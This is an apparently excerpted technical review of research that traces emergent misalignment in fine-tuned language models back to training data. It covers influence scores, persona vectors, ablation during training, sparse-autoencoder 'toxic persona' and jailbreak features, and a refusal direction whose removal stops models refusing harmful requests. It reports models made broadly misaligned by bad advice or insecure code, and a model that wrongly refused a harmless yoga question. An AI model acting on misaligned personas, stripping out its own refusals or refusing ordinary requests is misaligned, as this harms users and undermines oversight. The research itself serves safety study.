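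**Replace the gradient with a difference between two answers.** Training on z pulls the model away from the answer it would have given and toward the training answer. Kowal and colleagues therefore take the difference between the activations on these two answers as a stand-in for −g(z):

projection difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Both activations come from text that includes the question. This step is a plausible approximation, not a derivation, because the gradient concerns small changes that would make the training answer more probable, while the difference compares two separate texts. But it gives the score that Chen, Arditi and colleagues had already proposed, and it requires no gradients.

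**Drop the model's own answer.** What remains is the vector filter:

vector filter = v · a(training answer)

The vector filter saves the time needed to generate an answer for every training question, but it doesn't compare the training answer with the model's own. Suppose a history question about a massacre scores 5 on the evil direction with either answer, while a dangerous medical answer scores 2 and the model's own safe answer scores −1. The vector filter ranks the history example higher, 5 to 2. Projection difference gives the history example 0 and the medical example 3. This ranking is more sensible, because training on an answer the model already gives should change little.

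### Removing the examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested all four scores on datasets of misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Each dataset had equal numbers of good and bad examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a judge rate how evil the new model's answers were from 0 to 100.

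Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the evil score on every dataset. Training on only the top 10–20% often made the model more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 with the full dataset and about 10 with the selected subset. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets.

The faster scores worked well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad training answers resemble the harmful answers that the judge looks for. They did much worse on the GSM8K mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. In one GSM8K example, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, but the solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144 clips instead of 72. The solution is wrong but not recognizably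 evil, so it may project only weakly onto the evil direction before fine-tuning. Gradient methods can still give it a high score if learning the error changes the weights in a way that strengthens that direction.

The ranking of the methods also varied with the trait and the model. Projection difference was best at finding the opinions and medical advice that made Qwen sycophantic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the simple vector filter did well. Insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so there was no misalignment to trace in that case.

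| Method | What it uses | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradients, curvature and the loss on harmful answers | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradients, curvature and a concept direction | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Activations on the training answer and the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | Activations on the training answer | 57 seconds |

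The times for the gradient methods leave out the work of preparing the inverse curvature matrix, so the real gap is larger.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the scores on real data, OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), which contains more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, about 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score with an evil score of 0.8. The ranking is useful for choosing training data, though the evil scores are all very low. Some of the lower evil score may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

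### Why the scores disagree

The scores produce quite different rankings. Concept Influence and the two faster methods, projection difference and the vector filter, all use the same vector. These three mostly correlate more strongly with one another than the two faster methods do with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlate at only about 0.37 to 0.45 on the three datasets other than medical advice.

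Kowal and colleagues suggest that the methods capture different notions of influence. Gradient methods estimate how an example would change the weights, while the faster methods measure how closely the example matches the persona before fine-tuning. This difference can explain why the vector filter disagrees with influence functions. It can't explain why Concept Influence also disagrees with them, because Concept Influence and influence functions use the same training gradients and curvature and differ only in φ.

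A training example can change the loss on a harmful answer by making any of the answer's words more probable, through any layer, whereas the projection onto v changes only with movement along one direction at one layer. If harmful answers differed from ordinary ones only along that direction, the rankings should agree better. The modest correlation is therefore consistent with the data affecting behavior in other ways, but it could also come from words in the answers that have nothing to do with harm.

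Retraining on a dataset of half good and half bad examples can't easily show which ranking is better, because any score that separates the two halves will pass the test, even if it ranks the bad examples at random.

### When every example is bad

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Concept Influence*, avoids this problem by using datasets with no good examples. Each dataset has 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B and asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or whether to wait after a child swallows a battery.

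Their φ is based on a judge's scores rather than a concept direction. For each question, they sampled ten answers from the misaligned model and had a judge score them. They then weighted the gradient of each answer's log-probability by how far its score was from the average for that question. Harmful and harmless answers therefore get weights of opposite sign, and anything common to all the answers, such as writing in English, tends to cancel out. This is a better proxy for the judge's score than the probability of one fixed answer.

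Training on all the career advice led to 45% misaligned answers. Paulo and colleagues then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways, retraining 12 times for each:

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
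| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful questions and answers. It correctly labeled all the advice as unsafe, but its finer ranking of the examples did little to predict which ones would spread misalignment.

The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points lower for the least influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points higher for the most influential tenth. But training on the least influential examples still produced misaligned models. It also reduced bad career advice from about 95% of answers to just under 80%, so some examples may cause less misalignment partly because they teach the narrow task less well.

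They also compared WildGuard with EK-FAC on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the good from the bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance.) Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though EK-FAC's fifth contained more good advice. As with recalled facts, the examples that look most like the behavior are not necessarily the ones that cause it.

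Reading the examples explains only part of why some are more influential than others. One of the most influential is advice to a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential is advice to a software engineer with 14 years of experience to take a free beginners' course. More influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was moderate, and choosing examples by these qualities had less effect than choosing them by influence. An example's length predicted very little about its influence.

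Different models also respond to different examples. For automotive advice, the scores from most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for the same model trained with different random seeds. For career and educational advice, some correlations between models were negative. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama generally worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own scores.

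The training method can affect misalignment even when the model and data are the same. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while training all the weights produced 0.3% and moved the model the opposite way along their persona direction. An audit trail therefore has to record the training method as well as the data.

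### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

Insecure code is a harder case than bad advice because it has little in common with the harmful answers. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the code and the answers still produce similar gradients. They took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples and collected clearly harmful answers to unrelated questions from models fine-tuned on the insecure code. They then scored each code example by how closely its gradient matched those of the answers, using only the last four layers and no curvature information.

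| Model computing the gradients | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning, with harmful answers from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

In Mistral, insecure code matched the harmful answers much more closely than secure code did, but only after fine-tuning. In Qwen, the match was weak, and it reversed when the harmful answers came from Mistral. An AUC of 0.247 means secure code usually scored higher.

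Reddy and colleagues interpret the result as a detectable connection between insecure code and emergent misalignment. But it could instead arise because training on insecure code lowers the probability the model assigns to secure code. That would change the gradients of the secure examples whether or not the insecure ones cause harmful answers. Reddy and colleagues didn't remove the highest-scoring code and retrain, and the WildGuard comparison shows that a high AUC doesn't guarantee useful filtering.

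Reddy and colleagues did retrain models on a different problem, in which ordinary instruction data makes a model easier to trick into answering harmful requests. They scored all 939,343 examples in the instruction dataset Tulu 3 and removed the 20% that best matched unsafe answers. This lowered the success rate of one automated attack from 47.7% to 37% in a small Qwen model, from 38% to 30% in a Llama model and from 48% to 41% in an OLMo model. Filtering with a language-model judge instead left the rates at 47.3%, 39% and 46%. They computed all the scores from the gradients of one small Qwen model without any special fine-tuning, so the scores transferred well between models here. They suggest that general safety degradation is less specific to a model than the link between insecure code and unrelated harm.

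### Blocking the direction during training

None of these filtering experiments shows that the training data change the model's behavior through a concept direction. Concept Influence uses the direction to choose examples, but after retraining it measures only the model's behavior.

The closest test is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. At chosen layers, it removes a concept direction from the activations throughout training:

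a ← a − (v · a)v

where v has length 1. The model has to learn the narrow task without using that direction. Afterward, researchers switch the ablation off and test the model normally. If the bad data need the direction to cause broad misalignment, the model should learn to write insecure code but otherwise behave well.

This is largely what happened. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, give the results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model alongside those for their own methods:

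| Intervention during training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal component analysis | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labeled direction removed from the gradient, 1 pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labeled direction removed from the gradient, 2 passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
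| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Before any fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on 39.9% of these tasks. CAFT therefore kept more than 80% of the increase from training while preventing much of the broad misalignment. Principal component analysis, which finds the main axes along which activations vary, gave better directions than the sparse autoencoder. Drake and Eberstadt cite a roughly sixfold reduction for CAFT in a Mistral model as well.

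The result is good evidence that broad misalignment from insecure code normally depends on the ablated directions. But blocking some directions during training can also make the model learn the same behavior through others. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed a labeled direction from the gradient instead of the activations. Misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data, then rose to 3.3% after a second. They attribute the rise to the model learning new directions for the same persona.

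Their own method, GRASP, did not have this problem. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest pattern in each layer's weight change. It then restarts fine-tuning and keeps the weights from moving along those patterns. The direction comes from how training changed the weights, so no one has to label it.

Nadaf ran a stricter version of the ablation test on Qwen2.5-14B. The test gave the original model identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, so any difference in activations could only come from the described speaker. These differences gave a small subspace of persona directions, which was fixed before any fine-tuning.

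Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, with adherence to the narrow task falling from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf points out that giving reckless advice may itself be part of the persona, and that the same judge scored both outcomes. This test therefore can't show that the subspace carries only the broad effect, whereas the CAFT results suggest that this is the case for insecure code.

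### The finished model

Misalignment appears to depend much less on the direction once training is over. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, its misalignment rate fell by only 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%). When Drake and Eberstadt removed a single direction from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect in either study.

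In Nadaf's experiment, the direction seems necessary for learning broad misalignment but accounts for only about a third of it after training. The rest may depend on other mechanisms in the model, or ablation may have less effect when the model has not trained with it. Nadaf's data can't distinguish these explanations.

The direction also doesn't identify which weights store the behavior. Nadaf removed the same subspace from the gradients of the weights that write to the residual stream, and the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. Subtracting the persona component from a finished model's weight change didn't help either, and that component was only 0.3% of the total change. GRASP succeeded by changing gradients, but it derived its patterns from the weight changes themselves, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A direction useful for reading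 activations may not be useful for finding the weights that training needs to change.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues prevent a model from acquiring a trait by adding the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterward. Because the vector already shifts the model toward the trait, training changes the weights less in that direction. Kaczér and colleagues found that this method reduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 96.6% across four datasets. Drake and Eberstadt instead subtracted the persona direction while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, apparently because the weights had to change more to compensate. Subtracting random directions did not raise the rate.

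These opposite results are compatible. Both suggest that the direction affects what the model learns from bad data, but they don't show that it affects only misalignment. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, adding the evil vector left insecure coding intact but cut bad medical advice from 51.7% to 29.7% of answers to medical questions. It also interfered with reinforcement learning on ordinary math problems, where accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the vector but fell to 38% with a strong one.

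A model with a low rate of misaligned answers after any of these interventions may still be misaligned in some contexts. *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. It gave almost no misaligned answers under the standard test, but many on two of the eight questions when a system prompt mentioned coding. A test of whether CAFT blocks the effect of insecure code should include such prompts.

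### Swapping the direction between two models

A more direct test would swap activations along the persona direction between two models trained on different examples. Paulo and colleagues trained two suitable models on career advice, one without the most influential fifth of the examples and one without the least influential fifth. The models' misalignment rates differ by almost 15 percentage points. A researcher could run the more misaligned model and, at each token, replace its activation along the direction with the other model's value for the same text. If most of the 15-point gap disappeared, the difference in training examples would affect misalignment mostly through this direction.

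*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a related swap. It inserts the outputs of a fine-tuned model's attention heads into the original model to see which heads contribute to a misalignment direction. This compares the model before and after fine-tuning, so it measures the effect of the whole training set rather than of particular examples.

Any such test also has to choose a direction, and the published ones are not interchangeable. Kowal and colleagues derive theirs from evil and helpful prompts, Nadaf from reckless and cautious speakers, and Drake and Eberstadt from a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Nadaf found that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical. Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap after correcting for directions along which all activations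 tend to vary. The directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, and those for financial and sports advice only 0.04. The correction explains part of the disagreement, since the financial and sports directions had a similarity of 0.57 without it.

When Drake and Eberstadt removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its misalignment did not fall. An "evil" vector can therefore work well for finding harmful training examples in several datasets, even if none of those datasets misaligns the model through that direction.

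## Persona features: from an internal feature back to web documents

For most of the persona directions described so far, researchers chose a trait in advance and wrote prompts to bring it out. With a sparse autoencoder, they don't have to choose a trait, because it supplies up to millions of candidate features and they can compare the model before and after fine-tuning to see which ones changed. If those features existed before fine-tuning, they must come from pretraining, so researchers can look for the pretraining text that produced them. They could then trace the model's behavior beyond the fine-tuning examples to ordinary web pages.

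### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, made this comparison at OpenAI. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before any chat training. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice or insecure code and searched for the responsible features in four steps:

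1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and average each feature's activation.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each feature. Keep those that make the original model misaligned when added and the fine-tuned model less misaligned when subtracted, with at most 10% incoherent answers.
4. Interpret the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them most.

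Wang and colleagues focused on the ten strongest features. The one with the largest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's rules) that assign the model a persona. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the standard questions did not yet produce any misaligned answers.

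Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning would strengthen this feature. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model toward the toxic persona, its loss fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct-advice ones. Activating a feature the model already has is one way to fit bad advice, though the experiment doesn't prove that fine-tuning works this way. They propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning on narrow bad data amplifies the ones who would give such advice.

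Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that weakened most is also the most active feature on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model.

### The same search in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér, Flek and Mai (2026) repeat the search in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, then continue it into web text. They compare two fine-tuned copies of each model. One trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and the other on good answers from the same field. The shift of feature i is

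Δᵢ = (average activation in the misaligned copy) − (average activation in the aligned copy)

If a feature rises equally in both copies because both trained on medical text, its shift is zero.

Most of the 200 most amplified features had no obvious connection to misalignment, and many concerned the structure of prompts or conversations. The researchers read descriptions of the features and picked 126 candidates across the four models, favoring jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and harmful content. Steering with 25 of them made an aligned model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for harmful jailbreak personas produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same top 200 almost never had this effect in the three smaller models.

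The researchers chose the steering strength to maximize misalignment, so subtracting the feature from misaligned copies of Gemma 3 is better evidence of its role after fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 35% to 5% in the medical copy and from 27% to 6% in the security copy, but only from 25% to 16% in the legal copy. Even a large drop doesn't prove that the feature caused the misalignment, because strengthening a different feature can also reduce it. In Llama, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 23% to 2%.

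The size of a feature's shift did not predict its steering effect. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by shift in all three fields, but steering with it produced at most 10% misaligned answers. A feature for megalomaniacal declarations ranked 74th, 174th and 330th but produced about 36%.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, propose ranking features by their estimated effect on the output instead. For one answer, the score of a feature with direction d is

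δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at a prompt token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to a. The score estimates how much less probable the answer would become if the activation along d were set to its average. A feature can be very active and still score zero if the answer doesn't depend on it.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing rank features by the score for a misaligned answer minus the score for an aligned answer to the same prompt. In a model trained on inaccurate health information, the top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. Vetter and colleagues chose their candidates by change in activation, so they may have missed some important features.

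### Searching one million web documents

The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a proxy corpus, an open text collection that stands in for it. They took one million web documents, in equal numbers from 24 topics, from Dolma 3, the corpus released with the OLMo 3 models. For 23 of the features that had caused misalignment, they ran each document through the model, averaged the feature's activation over all the document's tokens, and ranked the documents by that average. This took up to eight days for Gemma 3.

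Many of the top documents were blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects, or descriptions of fictional characters from fan sites. Villains and domination were recurring themes, and some of these documents were first-person accounts of abuse. The documents for sarcasm features had little in common except a mocking tone. For some features, no topic accounted for more than 10% of the top 1,000 documents.

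To check the retrieval, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a feature's top 1,000 documents, presenting each one as the answer to a generic request. The targeted feature rose, as expected, in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of these it was among the 200 most amplified features. But they did not compare these results with training on random documents, so some of the rise may come from training an assistant to answer with web pages of any kind.

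### Training on what the search found

If these documents carry the persona, training on them might also make a model misaligned. For one feature in each of Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama, Vetter and colleagues took the 50,000 highest-ranked documents, filtered them for quality and harmful content, and had Llama write a question that each document could answer. They kept the 1,000 best pairs and made two datasets from them:

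- **Reformatted pairs.** GPT-4o-mini removed menus, bylines and other web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone.
- **Synthetic pairs.** GPT-4o-mini used the document only as a source of ideas and wrote a new question and answer.

They also made both kinds of dataset from random documents. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate:

| Training data | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
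|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatted, retrieved documents | 2.29% | 73.33% | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Random documents | 3.75% | 66.25% | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic, from retrieved documents | 6.25% | 16.25% | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic, from random documents | 3.75% | 9.17% | 3.96% | 8.75% |

Training on the reformatted documents mostly made the models incoherent. Only two of the 12 runs on these documents, both at a lower learning rate, kept incoherent answers below 10%, and fewer than 1% of the answers in those two runs were misaligned. After training on synthetic pairs made from the same documents, Gemma 3 stayed mostly coherent and gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time.

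The raw documents raised the targeted features, but neither they nor the reformatted versions produced coherent misalignment. Strengthening these features is apparently not enough to cause it. *An Emergent Mirage* similarly reports that abrupt changes in LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment, did not consistently accompany it.

Models gave misaligned answers more often when the seed documents were retrieved than when they were chosen at random. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, 50 of 960 answers (5.2%) were misaligned with retrieved documents, compared with 45 of 1,920 (2.3%) with random ones. Adjusted for model and learning rate, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with retrieved documents. Vetter and colleagues caution that these answers are not independent, since each model answered the same eight questions 30 times and they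 used a single random-number seed for fine-tuning.

They conclude that the retrieved content accounts for most of the effect in the synthetic pairs. But their filter also scored the retrieved documents for harmful content, and they apparently didn't filter the random documents, since all 1,100 went into the training and evaluation sets. Part of the difference could therefore come from the filter rather than the feature. Running random documents through the same filter would separate the two effects.

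Documents selected using one model's feature can also misalign another model. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.83% of the time after training on pairs from documents selected using Gemma 3's feature, a higher rate than when the documents were selected using its own.

### Format, phrasing or an existing persona

Vetter and colleagues leave open why the synthetic pairs work and the human-written documents don't. The format of the answers may matter. Both datasets pair a question with an answer, so the presence of a question can't by itself explain the difference. But the synthetic answers were written for their questions, while the human-written documents are web pages with questions added afterward.

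Other work confirms that format can have a large effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted training sets between advice and code without changing their content. For example, a false claim about blood donation became a Python function that gave the same wrong answer. These conversions cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

Machine phrasing may also matter. As far as Vetter and colleagues know, every fine-tuning dataset that has produced emergent misalignment contains machine-written text. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and answers, including vulnerable code and wrong math solutions. The model gave misaligned answers only when it also became incoherent, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. When GPT-4o minimally edited the human text before training, both the misalignment and the incoherence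 decreased. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on text unlike a model's own output damages the model. If so, human-written documents may make a model incoherent before any misalignment can appear. GPT-4o-mini had already cleaned up the reformatted documents, so light editing does not always prevent this.

Vetter and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant role rather than teaching a new one. A short synthetic answer would then indicate which of the characters learned in pretraining the assistant should answer as. A story about a villain teaches the model about the villain but doesn't train it to answer as one. This fits OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning on bad advice suppresses a feature that is most active where the assistant's reply begins.

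Li and colleagues argue against the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations. In four models trained on insecure code, prompts farther from the data got less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.75. When a system prompt told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. But the correlations with the system prompt varied widely between models, and OLMo's was about −0.65, roughly the same as after training on insecure code. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out a persona that becomes active mainly on prompts similar to the training data.

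Vetter and colleagues propose testing human-written answers to questions on the same subjects. If these caused coherent misalignment, the answer format would be the important factor; otherwise, machine phrasing would be the likelier explanation.

### Why high activation doesn't show where a feature came from

The search measures how a trained model responds to a document. A villain's monologue written after Gemma 3 was trained could activate its jailbreak feature as strongly as any page in Dolma 3, even though the model could not have learned from it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that a component's top-activating examples give correlational, not causal, explanations of its activity.

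The highest-ranked documents might not be the most important, even if every document in the corpus had been in the training data. Average activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the top 1,000 documents and the top 30,000. But the documents ranked 1,001 to 30,000 outnumber the top 1,000 by 29 to 1, so together they could activate the feature just as much. A document can also activate a feature strongly without influencing it much, for example if the model already predicts the document's text well.

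The proxy corpus adds further doubt because no one outside the companies knows whether a given document was in the training data of Gemma, Llama or Qwen. Vetter and colleagues argue that the real data are probably similar to the proxy, since both come mostly from web crawls. This makes it reasonable to use the proxy to study what kind of text activates a feature, but not to identify which documents the model learned it from. Sampling equally from 24 topics also gives rare topics more weight than they have on the web.

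A feature can seem to have different meanings in different corpora. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. In text from Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs; in Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date; and in novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora, and they found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. SAE features should be less prone to this problem than single neurons, but examples from one corpus aren't enough to establish a feature's meaning.

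Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is correlational and that the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they lacked the resources to do. Repeating the search on OLMo 3, which was trained on Dolma 3, would take fewer resources and remove the doubt about using a proxy corpus. It still would not show that the documents that activate a feature caused the model to learn it.

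### Removing the images behind a concept

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tried a removal test on an image classifier, which takes much less compute to retrain. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, they asked which training images taught a network a concept such as "snake". They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a small image network, on a tenth of the ImageNet photo collection. For each copy, they trained a linear probe to detect snakes from the activations of one layer. They used TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method, to score every training image by its importance to the probe's predictions.

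This method estimates the effect of training on each image, which a search by activation does not do. The top images showed whole snakes for deeper layers and snake-like textures for an earlier layer. Konz and colleagues also studied a more abstract concept, a boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one.

Konz and colleagues removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the networks, and trained new probes. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept, even after the removal of 10,000 images, about 8% of the training set. They conclude that the network learns a concept from many examples and doesn't depend on a few special ones.

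Several limitations weaken this result. TRAK gave most of the images similar scores, so removing the top-scoring ones may have differed little from removing images at random. The researchers also left the probes' own training images unchanged, so each new probe could still use labeled snakes to find a direction that separated snakes from other images, even if the original network had used a different direction. For the boundary concept, the test set had only 20 images, too few to detect a small change. The training set contained only about 2,200 snake images, so removing all of them would have been a smaller intervention and a more decisive test.

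Konz and colleagues also used only one attribution method. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn* (2026) applies a different method, for a similar purpose, to a vision transformer trained to recognize individual gorillas.

If language models learn personas in the same diffuse way, removing the 1,000 web pages that activate a villain feature most strongly would probably change little, because thousands of similar pages would remain. As with induction heads, a better test would be to pretrain a small model without a whole kind of text, such as fiction and commentary with cruel narrators.

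Researchers would also need a way to recognize the feature in the retrained model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two autoencoders trained on the same Llama activations with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. A missing villain feature might therefore mean only that the new autoencoder had divided up the activations differently. To avoid relying on matching features between autoencoders, researchers could also fine-tune the retrained model on bad advice and count its misaligned answers.

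## Refusal: which fine-tuning pairs change which features

Researchers can measure what a model learns from a fine-tuning example by taking one training step on it and recording what changes. This is more direct than searching for documents that activate a feature. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) does this for refusal, in which a chat model declines a request with words such as "I can't help with that".

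Mechanistic Data Attribution needs a known component to score, such as an induction head, and nobody has mapped a complete circuit for refusal. Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution (SMDA) instead fits a simple formula that predicts refusal from internal features, then estimates how each training example would change that formula.

### The refusal direction

Researchers can control refusal in one way by editing a single direction in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a candidate direction at each layer and token position by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, much as for persona vectors. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts, then tested it in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion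 parameters. Removing the direction from every layer sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

These interventions link a component to an output, but they don't show which training examples produced the component. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

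Habibi and colleagues used the same test to choose which layer to examine in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At layer 10 of 28, removing the direction eliminated refusals on their harmful validation prompts, and adding it caused refusals on 94% of the harmless ones. They used only 16 validation prompts of each kind.

### A regression in place of a circuit

Habibi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 10 and kept 75 of its 12,288 features, those whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, to predict how probable the model is to start its answer with "I can't":

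W = U⁻¹XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI

X has a row for each prompt and a column for each feature. Y contains the log-probability of "I can't" for each prompt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The result, W, has one weight per feature and is a surrogate, a simple model used in place of a complicated one.

The training data are 200 prompt-response pairs. Half are harmful requests with refusals from a publicly available safety dataset, and half are ordinary requests with helpful answers from the instruction dataset Alpaca. Habibi and colleagues added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal to match the phrase that Y measures.

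For each pair, they take one gradient step from the original model and rerun the evaluation prompts. They record the change in the log-probabilities, ΔY, and estimate the change in the features, ΔX, from the change in layer 10's activations. To first order, the weights then change by

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹[ΔXᵀY − (ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX)W + XᵀΔY]

The formula is easier to read with its terms regrouped:

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹[Xᵀ(ΔY − ΔX W) + ΔXᵀ(Y − XW)]

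ΔX W is the change in refusal that the old weights predict from the new feature activations, so the first term covers only the change that those weights don't predict. The second term depends on Y − XW, the surrogate's existing errors.

Suppose there is only one feature and one prompt, the feature's activation is 2, and the log-probability of "I can't" is −20. Without a penalty, the weight is −10. If a training step raises the log-probability to −18 and leaves the activation unchanged, the weight rises to −9. If the step also lowers the activation to 1.8, the weight stays at −10. Refusal becomes more probable in both cases, but the weight changes only in the first. ΔW therefore measures a change in how features relate to refusal, not a change in the probability of refusal.

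The split can help explain why some pairs matter more than others. For example, one feature responds to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups. Refusal pairs raised its weight more than helpful pairs did, although both kinds changed its activation about equally. The difference came from ΔY, because refusal pairs raised the probability of "I can't" more.

### The story about a warthog

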